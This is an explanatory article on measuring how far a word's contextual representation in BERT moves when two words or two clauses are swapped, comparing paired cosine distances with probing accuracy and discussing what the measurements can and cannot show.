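# Comparing a word's representation before and after a change to the sentence: what the distance shows about a language model

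## Layers, distances and probes: the background

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers (a vector), which it revises at every layer using the surrounding text. A word's vector at one layer in a particular sentence is called a contextual representation. Changing the sentence usually changes this representation, so researchers can study a model by making a small, controlled change to a sentence (a perturbation), running both versions through the model and measuring how far a given word's vector has moved. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) applies this method to swapped words in the model BERT, and interprets the movement as a sign that BERT encodes the oddity of the altered sentence in the swapped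 words themselves. How much a distance can show depends on how the network produces the vectors.

### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A word missing from that vocabulary is split into several tokens, so a plural ending, for example, can be its own token. One word may therefore have several vectors, and anyone who wants a single vector for the word has to pick one or average them.

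Every token in the vocabulary has a fixed starting vector, its embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Because the embedding is the same wherever the token appears, it would not by itself let the model tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The model therefore adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model learns these position embeddings during training. BERT works this way, and also adds a vector that marks which of two input sentences the token belongs to. The sum of these vectors enters the first layer.

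A swap changes a word's vector even at this stage. Suppose "at" moves from fifth place to sixth. Its token embedding stays the same, but its position embedding changes from P₅ to P₆, so the difference vector (the new sum minus the old one) is P₆ − P₅. Any other word that made the same move would have the same difference vector, whether the resulting sentence was gibberish or good English.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers, and each of its vectors has 768 numbers. Every layer has two main steps, attention and a feed-forward network.

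Attention mixes information between tokens. From each token's current vector the model computes three others, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector with three learned matrices. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the number of dimensions, which gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights α that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

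aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The smaller BERT runs 12 of these "heads" side by side in each layer and combines their outputs. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately, with the same weights at every position. The model adds each step's output to that step's input vector. This gives each token a running total, called the residual stream, that passes through all the layers. A normalization step keeps the numbers in a manageable range.

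Paired distance is the distance between a token's representations in two versions of a sentence. A pair of sentences that Jurafsky and Martin use to explain attention also illustrates it. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," the word "it" refers to the chicken. Replacing "tired" with "wide" makes "it" refer to the road. In BERT, "it" is the same token in the same position in both versions, so its paired distance is exactly 0 before the first layer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens, so any later difference must come through attention. In the first layer, it comes directly from "tired" or "wide". In later layers, it also comes indirectly, through other tokens that have already taken in information from the changed word.

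Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so after a single layer the representation of practically every token in the sentence has moved a little, including that of the "The" at the beginning. The fact that a token's representation moved is therefore not a finding by itself.

The residual stream is a running sum, so the difference between two versions of a token is also a running sum. After any layer, it approximately equals the difference at the input plus the differences in what each layer has added since. The equality is approximate because normalization rescales the vector along the way. The distance between the two versions can therefore fall as well as rise across layers. Later layers may add much the same thing to both versions, which makes an early difference smaller relative to the whole vector, or they may add something that cancels it.

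### Both directions, or only from the left

BERT is bidirectional, which means every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. GPT and most chatbots since then work from left to right. They are trained to predict the next token, which would be trivial if they could already attend to it. A mask therefore sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero.

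BERT needs a different training task for the same reason. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict the original tokens at those positions. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. So about 1.5% of the tokens in BERT's training input were wrong words that the model had to correct. The training did not include swapped words, but representations that distinguish a misplaced word would still be of some use to a model trained this way. It is therefore plausible, even before any measurement, that BERT encodes anomalies.

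In a left-to-right model, the mask prevents a change from affecting earlier tokens. "It" comes before "tired" and "wide", so its representation is identical in the two chicken sentences at every layer and cannot reflect which noun the pronoun refers to. If someone swaps the fifth and sixth words of a sentence, the first four have a paired distance of zero at every layer, and only the swapped words and those after them can change. A researcher who compares the swapped words with the average of all other tokens includes those zeros in the average, which makes the swapped words look more exceptional than they are. Averaging only the later tokens gives a fairer baseline.

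Swapping the words also changes the context available to each. The word now in sixth place can draw on its partner, which used to come after it and was hidden, while the partner, now in fifth place, can no longer draw on that word. This would account for some of the change in their representations even if the new order were acceptable.

Jurafsky and Martin note that in a left-to-right model, the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers but usually the next token in the highest layers, because the model has to predict it there. A large distance in the last layers may therefore mostly reflect a change in the predicted next token.

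### Cosine and Euclidean distance

Most of this research uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. The cosine of the angle is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

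The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so their cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) raises the dot product to 48 and the first length to 10. The cosine is then 48/50 = 0.96, so the distance is unchanged.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of two vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) nearly quadruples the distance, to √(4 + 25), or about 5.39.

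Cosine and Euclidean distance can disagree about which vectors are close. In another chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin represent words by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near them in Wikipedia. "Cherry" comes out as (442, 8, 2), "digital" as (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" as (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine distance is about 0.004 between "digital" and "information" and about 0.98 between "digital" and "cherry", which fits the words' meanings. By Euclidean distance, "digital" is closer to "cherry" (about 2,404) than to "information" (about 2,833), only because the much higher counts for "information" make its vector much longer. Cosine distance removes this effect of length, but it also stays at zero when a perturbation stretches a token's vector without turning it.

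Cosine distance is also not proportional to the angle. For small angles, it grows roughly with the square of the angle, so a distance of 0.04 corresponds to about 16 degrees and a distance of 0.08 to only about 23. Plotting cosine distances instead of angles therefore makes small movements look smaller and large ones look larger. A raw distance doesn't mean much on its own either, because a model's representations tend to crowd into similar directions, a property called anisotropy.

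Both measures reduce hundreds of numbers to one and discard the direction of the movement. The vectors (4, 3) and (1.76, 4.68) both lie at a cosine distance of 0.04 from (3, 4), but on opposite sides of it. In 768 dimensions, far more directions are possible, so two perturbations can move a token's representation the same distance while changing quite different things about it.

### Probes

The more common way to find out what a representation contains is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run inputs x through a trained model without changing its weights, collect the representations f(x) at some layer, and train a separate, usually simple classifier, the probe, to predict a property z from them. For swapped words, z has two values, "swapped" and "intact". The probe learns from labeled examples, and the probing accuracy is the share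 of new examples it classifies correctly.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with chance accuracy, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% when two labels are equally common. If nine sentences in ten were intact, a probe could score 90% by always answering "intact", so researchers usually balance the classes, as in the test sets that Mohebbi and colleagues used. Those sets hold 10,000 sentences per task, so guessing would rarely score more than a percentage point above or below 50%.

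Training one probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy across layers. If accuracy is near chance at a layer, this kind of probe cannot recover the property from that layer's representations. A rise in accuracy means that the property has become easier to recover, but not that new information about the sentence has appeared, because each layer's output is computed only from the output of the layer below. If the full set of vectors at layer 8 is enough to determine whether two words have changed places, then so is the full set at layer 1, though a simple classifier might be unable to extract the answer there.

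A probe's result also depends on its input. Many sentence-level probes receive the average of all the token vectors. Before the first layer, a swapped sentence and its original contain the same token embeddings and the same position embeddings, combined differently, so their averages are identical (leaving normalization aside) and no probe could use them to tell the sentences apart. Yet the paired distance of each swapped word is already above zero, because the word's two vectors differ by the P₆ − P₅ from before.

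Paired distance and probe accuracy can also disagree in higher layers. Paired distance compares a sentence with its own original, while a probe labels each sentence without the original, using one rule for thousands of sentences. If swapping moves every word's representation a long way but in a different direction each time, the distances will be large, but a simple probe may do no better than chance. If it moves every representation slightly in one shared direction, the distances will be small, but the probe may be very accurate.

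A good score can also reflect the probe more than the model, since a powerful classifier may memorize patterns in its training data. Belinkov describes a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They trained the same probe on randomized labels, which it can only memorize, and subtracted its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. They called the difference selectivity. The control suits properties of single words, but Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. This limitation matters here because "contains a swap" is a property of a whole sentence. Another comparison is with a probe trained on a copy of the model with random weights.

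Distances avoid this particular problem because nothing is trained that could memorize. Belinkov counts methods that compare word representations directly, including methods that perturb the input, as a kind of probing without parameters. But unlike a probe's predictions, a distance can't be checked against a label, so the researcher must decide what it means.

### The chain of inference

To get from "this word's vector moved" to "the model represents this word as wrong, and that matters for what it does", a researcher has to establish five things:

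1. The input changed.
2. The token's vector moved.
3. It moved more than a baseline.
4. The movement tracks the anomaly, and not something that came with it.
5. The model uses that information.

Each link needs its own evidence, which is harder to get for links further down the list. The researcher controls the change to the input, but it is still worth checking the tokens, because a scrambled word may break into more pieces than the original did, and the comparison is then no longer between two single vectors. Movement is the paired distance. The obvious baseline is the untouched tokens of the same sentence, but they kept their positions while the swapped words did not, so part of any gap between the two groups comes from the change in position.

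An anomaly (a perturbation that leaves the text ungrammatical, implausible or misspelled) always brings other changes, which may also move a word's representation. A swap gives words new positions and neighbors, and a replacement changes the topic a little or introduces a rarer word. A perturbation that makes the same changes without creating an anomaly can separate these effects. "She quickly left" and "She left quickly" differ by a swap of neighboring words, but both are grammatical. If such swaps move representations as far as ungrammatical swaps do, the distance measures reordering. The same applies to replacement. Both chicken sentences are acceptable, yet BERT's vector for "it" may well move when "tired" becomes "wide", as it should, because the pronoun now refers to something else.

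The probe has learned to pick out the altered sentences, so a match between its accuracy curve and the distance curve gives some support for this link. The support is weak because 12 layers give only 12 points to compare, and two quantities that both grow toward the upper layers will correlate whatever the reason.

A probe can extract information that the model does not use. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing, and paired distance has the same limitation. Minneker (2026), in the lecture notes *Interpretability*, distinguishes representational evidence, such as probes provide, from causal evidence, such as patching provides. In patching, a researcher copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. Other interventions erase a property from the representations and test whether the model's predictions get worse. Distance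 and probing accuracy are both measured on the same internal vectors, so even perfect agreement between them does not show whether anything later in the network depends on the difference.

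## Two swapped words in BERT

By 2021, researchers knew that a probe could tell from BERT's representations whether two neighboring words had changed places. They did not know which tokens held that information, because the probes read one vector for the whole sentence. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore measured which tokens the probe relied on, how far each token's representation moved after a swap, and where attention patterns changed. All three measurements identified the swapped words, and the team concluded that BERT encodes the odd word order in those words' representations. However, a swap also gives words new positions and new neighbors, and the study does not separate these effects from the effect of the odd word order.

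### The task

The sentences come from Bigram Shift, one of ten probing tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and swapped one random pair of neighboring words (a bigram) in half of them, as in "What you are doing out there?" The probe has to label each sentence as intact or altered. The task is part of SentEval, a toolkit for testing sentence representations, and has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences.

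Conneau and colleagues also tested how well classifiers could detect swaps from simple cues. One classifier received the average of fixed word vectors, which carries no information about word order, and scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing. Another used word pairs and reached 63.8%, since some swaps produce pairs that are rare in English. To estimate an upper limit, they asked people recruited online to judge 1,000 test sentences, and the majority verdict was correct for 98.0%. Even a perfect judge of English would make some errors, because a random swap occasionally leaves an acceptable sentence.

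### Accuracy by layer

Mohebbi and colleagues used the smaller BERT. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence except the marker that BERT places at the start of every input, and trained a probe on these averages. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had already run the task on the same model in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (2019), but they gave their probes only that marker's vector. The two methods give quite different results across the layers.

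| Layer | Accuracy from the average of the tokens | Accuracy from the opening marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 72% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 84% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 87% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 88% | 81.4% |
| 6 | 90% | 82.9% |
| 7 | 91% | 83.0% |
| 8 | 91% | 83.9% |
| 9 | 91% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 86.7% |
| 11 | 90% | 86.8% |
| 12 | 89% | 86.4% |

With the average, accuracy rises mostly in the first three layers, then climbs slowly to a plateau at layers 7 to 10 and drops slightly at the end. It starts low because swapping two words leaves the average of the input embeddings unchanged. After one layer, the averages differ enough to give 57% accuracy.

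The opening marker is the same token in the same place in every sentence, so its vector can reflect a swap only through attention. The information takes several more layers to reach that vector in a form that a probe can use. At layer 3, a probe has 65% accuracy with the opening marker's vector and 84% with the average.

BERT's accuracy curve for this task therefore depends on whether accuracy is measured from the average of the token vectors or from the opening marker. If the distances closely follow the curve for the average, they must follow the curve for the opening marker less closely. The average suits a study of individual tokens because it includes the swapped words. Some agreement between its curve and the distances is also expected, because both come from the same token vectors. If the swap changed no token's vector at a layer, accuracy there could not exceed chance.

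The result depends on what BERT learned in training, at least for the opening marker. When Jawahar and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, accuracy was between 49.9% and 50.1% at every layer. Averaging an untrained BERT's token vectors might give higher accuracy. Conneau and colleagues got 70.6% on the same task with an untrained network of another type, which combined its token vectors by taking the largest value in each dimension.

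### Which tokens the probe relied on

To find out which tokens mattered to the probe, Mohebbi and colleagues used gradient attribution. The score of token i at layer l is

Score(hᵢˡ) = (∂yˡ / ∂hˡ_avg) · hᵢˡ

Here hᵢˡ is the token's representation, hˡ_avg is the average the probe received, and yˡ is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The gradient ∂yˡ/∂hˡ_avg has 768 numbers, one for each dimension of the average, and each number is the rate at which the probability changes with that dimension.

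All tokens in a sentence share this gradient, so their scores differ only because their vectors do. A token gets a high score if its vector extends far in the direction that raises the probability of the correct answer. A token whose vector is at right angles to that direction scores zero, however long the vector is. The score therefore depends on direction, which paired distance doesn't measure.

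In one test sentence, the attribution scores of "at" and "the" stood out from the rest only when the two words were swapped. To check this across the test set, the researchers labeled every token in the swapped pair 1 and every other token 0, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between these labels and the attribution scores. The average correlation grew markedly over the first few layers in the altered sentences, but not in the originals.

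This correlation cannot reach 1, because the labels have only two values. In a 12-token sentence with two swapped tokens, its maximum is 0.65, which it reaches when the swapped tokens have the two highest scores. In a 20-token sentence, the maximum is 0.52. A moderate average correlation can therefore reflect a nearly perfect ranking.

The scores depend on a trained probe, so the authors trained new probes on a tenth of the data and compared the scores. For Bigram Shift, the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84, averaged over sentences and layers. The pattern therefore does not depend on one particular training set. Both sets of probes learned from the real labels, though, so this check cannot replace Hewitt and Liang's control, which uses randomized labels.

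Attribution shows where a probe finds its evidence. This is informative because the evidence could have been in the final punctuation or spread evenly over the sentence. But BERT itself may not use the same evidence.

### How far the swapped words moved

A paired distance requires both versions of a sentence, and SentEval does not record which words its creators inverted. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore made their own pairs by swapping two random neighboring words in each intact sentence of the test set, leaving the beginning of the sentence and punctuation marks in place. The probing accuracies come from SentEval's own inverted sentences, so the distances and the accuracies are based on different swaps made in nearly the same way.

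They ran both versions through BERT and calculated the cosine distance between each token's two representations. They matched tokens by word rather than position, so "at" in its old position was compared with "at" in its new one. They then averaged the distances at each layer, separately for the swapped tokens and the other tokens, and plotted the two curves together with probing accuracy.

The curve for the swapped tokens followed the accuracy curve, which the authors took as support for their hypothesis that BERT encodes abnormalities in those tokens. They described the two curves as highly correlated, but neither the paper nor its accompanying blog post, *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, gives a correlation coefficient.

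A correlation coefficient would not have added much, because even the logarithm of the layer number, which contains no information about BERT, has a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the 12 accuracies from the averaged tokens. The layer number itself has a correlation of 0.72.

Comparing sentences within one layer would be a much stricter test. If the distance reflects oddity, then at layer 6, for example, the probe should be more confident that a sentence is inverted when the representations of the swapped words have moved further. This test would have thousands of data points instead of 12, and depth could not produce the correlation, because every point would come from the same layer.

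### Where attention changed

Mohebbi and colleagues then looked for the source of the movement in the attention step. Attention weights are an unreliable guide to how much one token contributes to another, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) explained in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Attention adds up transformed vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. BERT often gives large weights to the marker at the end of a sentence, whose transformed vectors are short. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector.

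Mohebbi and colleagues calculated this length for each pair of tokens in each layer, combining all 12 heads:

βᵢⱼ = ‖ Σ_heads αᵢⱼ f(hⱼ) ‖

In this formula, αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j in one head, and f(hⱼ) is token j's vector after that head's value and output matrices have transformed it. The double bars denote the length of the vector inside them. The β values for a sentence form a square map whose row i shows how much each token contributes to token i.

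Swapping two words changes the order of the map's rows and columns, so subtracting one map from the other directly would compare different words. The researchers first restored the original order by exchanging the swapped words' rows and columns in the altered sentence's map. They then took the absolute difference between the two maps at each entry. Because the swap occurs in a different place in each sentence, they centered the results on it before averaging them over all the examples.

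Most of the change was in and around the swapped pair, but it spread slightly to other tokens in the higher layers. Mohebbi and colleagues concluded that shifts in the swapped words' representations can be traced to changes in attention.

That is plausible, but the maps cannot show that attention responded to an anomaly. The map would change even for a head that always attends to the next token. In "She waited at the station", "waited" attends to "at", "at" to "the", and "the" to "station". In "She waited the at station", "waited" attends to "the", "the" to "at", and "at" to "station". Three rows of the map have changed, all at or beside the swap. The map would also change between two acceptable sentences, such as "She quickly left" and "She left quickly", because the head responds only to order.

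The maps record only the length of each contribution, so they don't show when only its direction changes. They also leave out the residual stream, which carries each token's earlier vector past the attention step. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the inventors of the method, included the residual connection and normalization. It found that mixing information between tokens affects the representations less than researchers had assumed. Some of the distance at a given layer may therefore have been present before the token entered that layer.

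### Position, neighbors or oddity

When "She waited at the station" becomes "She waited the at station", the word "at" moves from third place to fourth. Its neighbors change from "waited" and "the" to "the" and "station", and the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Any of these changes could shift the representation of "at", and each would have a different effect if it acted alone.

| Explanation | Distance before layer 1 | Distance across the layers | Words beside the swapped pair | Swaps that leave an acceptable sentence |
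|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position alone | Above zero | Shrinks as information about position fades | Move no more than distant words | Move words as far as odd swaps do |
| New neighbors alone | Zero | Grows as the network adds more context | Move more than distant words | Move words as far as odd swaps do |
| Encoded oddity | Zero | Grows as the anomaly becomes easier to detect | Move little, if the swapped words carry the oddity | Move words much less than odd swaps do |

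Position must contribute something to the distance, because the two versions of "at" have different position embeddings before the first layer. Its share should shrink in higher layers. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) trained linear probes to predict a token's place in the sentence. The predictions were almost perfect in BERT's lowest three layers and gradually got worse in higher ones. Mohebbi and colleagues' probe for sentence length showed a similar decline, from 91% accuracy at layer 1 to 44% at layer 12.

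The observed distance rises through the layers, following the accuracy curve. If position were the whole explanation, the distance should be largest in the lowest layers and then fall. Position cannot explain the probe's success either, since intact and inverted sentences both have words in third place, fourth place and so on. But position may still account for part of the gap between swapped and other tokens in the lower layers.

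The swapped words' new neighbors are a much harder explanation to rule out. Luo and colleagues also took 1,000 words that each appeared in at least ten different sentences and measured how similar each word's representations were across those sentences, correcting for anisotropy. Similarity was highest in the lower layers and decreased in the higher ones. The sentences were ordinary film-review text with no swapped words, so a change of context alone should make distance rise with depth.

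BERT's representation of a word varies a good deal even when the word's meaning stays the same. *Lost in Context?* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) compares occurrences of the same word in the same dictionary sense. In BERT's last layer, their average cosine similarity was 0.67, which is a cosine distance of 0.33. The average similarity of randomly chosen words was 0.47. For "neurotic", in a single sense, the average was 0.39, lower than for random words, although the example sentences were all normal. The paper compares entirely different sentences, so its distances don't estimate the effect of a single swap. They do show that BERT's representations of a word can be far apart when nothing is wrong with either sentence.

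If BERT encodes the oddity of the swapped words, the distance should also rise. BERT has to combine information from several tokens to detect that "the at" is out of place, which it can't do before the first layer. The distance due to oddity should therefore start at zero and grow at the layers where the probe improves. Mohebbi and colleagues found this pattern, but the change in neighboring words alone could produce a similar curve.

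The existing data allow a partial test using the words on either side of the swapped pair. "Waited" has a new neighbor on its right and "station" has a new one on its left, but both keep their positions. If their representations move much further than those of words at the other end of the sentence, then new neighbors have a large effect even without a change of position. The published comparison cannot show this because it averages the adjacent words with all the other tokens. The attention maps do suggest some change around the swap, though most of it is in the swapped words.

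BERT's representations of the adjacent words might also partly reflect the oddity, since "waited the" is an unusual pair too. If they moved a lot, that would show that the effect extends beyond the swapped words, but not whether context or oddity caused it.

### Unusual pairs and bad grammar

It is also hard to say what "oddity" means here, because a swap can break a sentence's grammar but also usually creates pairs of words that rarely occur together. A model could detect these pairs without representing grammar.

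In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained several copies of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, from scratch. One copy learned from natural text, and the others from text in which the words of each sentence had been shuffled in different ways. They then trained Bigram Shift probes on each copy's final layer. Accuracy was 81.8% for the model trained on natural text, 58.4% for a model trained on fully shuffled sentences, and 75.4% when the shuffling kept pairs of neighboring words together.

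That model was never trained on sentences in their natural order, yet it achieved about four fifths of the natural model's improvement over guessing. It did much worse on a more direct test of grammar, in which Sinha and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the singular and plural forms of a verb. The natural model gave the correct form the higher probability in 91.2% of cases, while the model trained on shuffled pairs did so in only 61.3%.

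A high score on Bigram Shift can therefore come largely from knowing which words tend to stand next to each other. BERT's 91% is still not trivial, since it is far above the 63.8% that Conneau and colleagues got from word pairs alone. But even if the distances track the same information as the probe, that information may be closer to how rarely the words occur in this order than to whether the sentence is grammatical. Mohebbi and colleagues also found very similar patterns in RoBERTa, so the concern applies to both models.

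### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The simplest additional comparison is between swaps that make the sentence odd and swaps that leave it acceptable, such as changing "quickly left" to "left quickly". If acceptable swaps move the words' representations much less, at matched positions and with similar words, oddity is a better explanation for the distance than reordering.

The test set already contains some acceptable swaps, but not many. People misjudged about 20 of the 1,000 sentences in Conneau and colleagues' survey. Even if all 20 were acceptable swaps, they would make up only about 4% of the inverted sentences. At that rate, there would be about 200 among the roughly 5,000 pairs that Mohebbi and colleagues could build from the intact half of the test set. A researcher would need to write or collect more, and to account for word frequency, because acceptable swaps often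 involve adverbs, while random swaps involve all kinds of words.

Position and neighbors can also be varied separately. Adding one to every position number that BERT receives moves the whole sentence one place to the right, which changes each word's absolute position but not its neighbors. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) suggests another way to isolate position. It compares representations of the same term at different places in many passages, then averages the similarities for each distance between places. The context varies between passages, but averaging should reduce its influence. Neither method fully captures a swap, in which the two words also change position relative to each other.

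One could vary the neighbors alone by replacing a single word with another that fits. Changing "She waited at the station" to "She waited near the station" keeps "the" in the same position but changes the word on its left. The paired distance for "the" then shows how far an ordinary change of neighbor moves its representation.

A stricter design would use word orders that are correct in one sentence and wrong in another. "What are you doing out there?" is correct, and "What you are doing out there?" is odd. When the sentence ends in "is dangerous", the reverse is true: "What you are doing out there is dangerous" is correct, and "What are you doing out there is dangerous" is odd. In all four sentences, "are" and "you" sit between "What" and "doing", so only the rest of the sentence determines which order is wrong.

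For each ending, a researcher can subtract the representation of "you" in the correct sentence from its representation in the odd one. When the sentence becomes odd, "you" moves one place to the left in the question and one place to the right in the statement. The effects of position and neighbors should therefore point in roughly opposite directions in the two difference vectors, while a general signal of oddity should point in the same direction. A negative cosine between the vectors would suggest that position and neighbors have the larger effect, and a positive cosine would suggest that oddity does. The paired distances might be identical in both cases. One set of four sentences would not be enough, because a neighbor's effect can depend on the rest of the sentence, but the same construction works with many other words.

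A researcher could also use the existing probes to calculate how much of each swapped word's difference vector lies in the direction to which the probe is sensitive. The gradient in the attribution formula gives this direction. If the difference vector had length 10 and its component in the probe's direction had length 1, that component would account for only 1% of the squared length. The probe might still be very accurate, but nearly all of the movement would be in directions it does not use.

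## Two swapped clauses and the word that joins them

Swapping two neighboring words changes their positions, gives them new neighbors and usually breaks the grammar, all at the same time. In a second experiment, Mohebbi and colleagues swapped whole clauses joined by "and" or "but", so that these changes mostly affected different words. The joining word's representation changed, while those of the other words hardly did. They inferred that BERT encodes the oddity of the new order in the joining word's representation. The result makes position an unlikely cause of the distance, but the joining word's new neighbors remain a very good explanation.

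### The experiment

The sentences come from Coordination Inversion, another of the probing tasks by Conneau and colleagues. Each sentence has two clauses joined by a conjunction, and in half of the sentences the clauses are swapped. Mohebbi and colleagues give the example "the glass broke and i cut myself", which becomes "i cut myself and the glass broke". Both versions are grammatical, so a reader has to judge whether the events come in a sensible order.

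Spotting swapped clauses is much harder than spotting two swapped words. People recruited online judged 85.0% of the sentences correctly, compared with 98.0% for word swaps. A classifier that used word pairs scored only 55.7%. But a recurrent network with random weights, which received ordinary word vectors as input, reached 68.3%, so some of the inverted sentences must contain fairly simple clues.

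A probe given the average of BERT's token vectors is 55% accurate at layer 1 and doesn't pass the random network's score until layer 6. Its accuracy peaks at 76% in layer 9 and falls to 72% in layer 12. From layer 9 onward, a probe given the opening marker's vector is two to four percentage points more accurate than one given the average vector, although the marker's vector was the worse input for word swaps.

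No sentence appears in the task in both orders, so Mohebbi and colleagues had to make the pairs. They kept the 9,883 of the 10,000 test sentences that contain "and" or "but", and restored the original clause order in the inverted ones. Since half of the test set is inverted, this gives just under 5,000 pairs. The distances therefore come from the same inverted sentences as the probing accuracies, unlike the distances for the word swaps.

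For each layer, the team then plotted the joining word's paired distance, its attribution score (how much it contributed to the probe's correct answers) and the probing accuracy. The three curves had a similar shape, though the paper does not quantify the similarity. The distance for the remaining words stayed low.

### Position and neighbors come apart

Each clause in the glass sentence has three words, so "and" is the fourth word in both versions. It keeps its position embedding, and its paired distance before the first layer is exactly 0. The other six words move four places. If a change of position caused the distance, the vectors for those six words should have moved the most, and the vector for "and" should not have moved.

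The clauses are not always equally long. In "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one", exchanging them moves "but" by one place and the words in the clauses by seven or eight. "But" would move further if one clause were very short and the other very long, so it would be worth repeating the measurement on equal clauses only. Still, the overall pattern is hard to explain mainly by position. Position is also a less likely explanation for the word-swap result, because a word's representation seems to change less when the word moves eight places with its clause than when it trades places with its neighbor.

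In the glass sentence, "and" is the only word that gets a new neighbor on both sides. It first stands between "broke" and "i", then between "myself" and "the". "Glass" and "cut" keep both of their neighbors, and the four words at the edges of the clauses each get one new one. In longer sentences, most words are well inside a clause and keep their immediate surroundings. If only new neighbors mattered, the joining word's representation would move and the average over all the other words would hardly change, which is what Mohebbi and colleagues found.

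The representations of function words such as "and" also vary a great deal even without a deliberate change to the sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared representations of the same word in different, unaltered sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. After a correction for anisotropy, function words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest similarities in every layer. In ELMo, "and" was among the five lowest of all words. An ordinary change of context could therefore move "and" a long way, so an average over all words is a poor baseline for it.

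Besides new neighbors and oddity, the relation between the two events could explain a change in the vector for "and". The word often implies that one event followed or caused another. In the original sentence, the broken glass presumably caused the cut. In the inverted one, perhaps the speaker cut a finger and then dropped the glass, which is a different but possible accident. A model that represents how the two events are related should change its vector for "and" even if it represents neither sentence as odd.

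Mohebbi and colleagues also write that the joining word plays a pivotal role in making the two sentence representations distinct. Cosine distance exaggerates this role. For vectors of length 1, a cosine distance of d corresponds to a straight-line movement of √(2d). In an invented example, "and" has a distance of 0.09 and each of 14 other words has a distance of 0.01. "And" then moves 0.42, and the others move 0.14 each. If the 14 small movements point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 0.53, which is more than the movement of "and". If they all point the same way, it is nearly 2. The other words can therefore matter to a probe that takes the average as input, even if their distance curves are flat. The attribution scores are better evidence for the joining word's role.

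### Clauses that can trade places

The experiment lacks a set of clauses that can swap places without making the sentence odd. For example, "Ann sang and Bob danced" can become "Bob danced and Ann sang". "And" is still the third word, but the words on either side of it are new. Adding pairs in which the order of the clauses matters to the story would separate the remaining explanations.

| Original | Clauses exchanged | What changes around "and" |
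|---|---|---|
| Ann sang and Bob danced | Bob danced and Ann sang | Its neighbors |
| Ann apologized and Bob left | Bob left and Ann apologized | Its neighbors and the implied story |
| The egg hatched and the chick grew | The chick grew and the egg hatched | Its neighbors, the implied story and its plausibility |

If "and" moves about equally far in all three kinds of pair, the change in neighboring words is enough to explain the distance. If it moves further for Ann's apology than for her song, the model probably represents something about how the events are connected. Only a still larger move for the egg and the chick would favor oddity as an explanation. Testing this would require hundreds of pairs of each kind, with similar lengths and equally common words.

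The existing test set may already hold many harmless exchanges. People misjudged about 150 of the 1,000 sentences in the survey by Conneau and colleagues. If all of these were acceptable inverted sentences, they would make up about 30% of the inverted sentences, compared with about 4% for word swaps. The true share is probably lower, since people also reject some normal sentences. One could ask people to rate all the inverted sentences, then check whether the representation of "and" moves less in those they accept. This would take more ratings than the survey collected. The survey averaged 2.9 usable judgments per sentence for this task, compared with 12 for word swaps.

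In a left-to-right model, the joining word could not play the role that Mohebbi and colleagues give it, because its vector cannot reflect the clause that follows. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran Coordination Inversion on five such models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave the probes only the last token's vector. Accuracy still rose to a plateau, generally in the middle layers. Transformers can therefore encode the order of the clauses without relying on the joining word, though BERT may rely on it.

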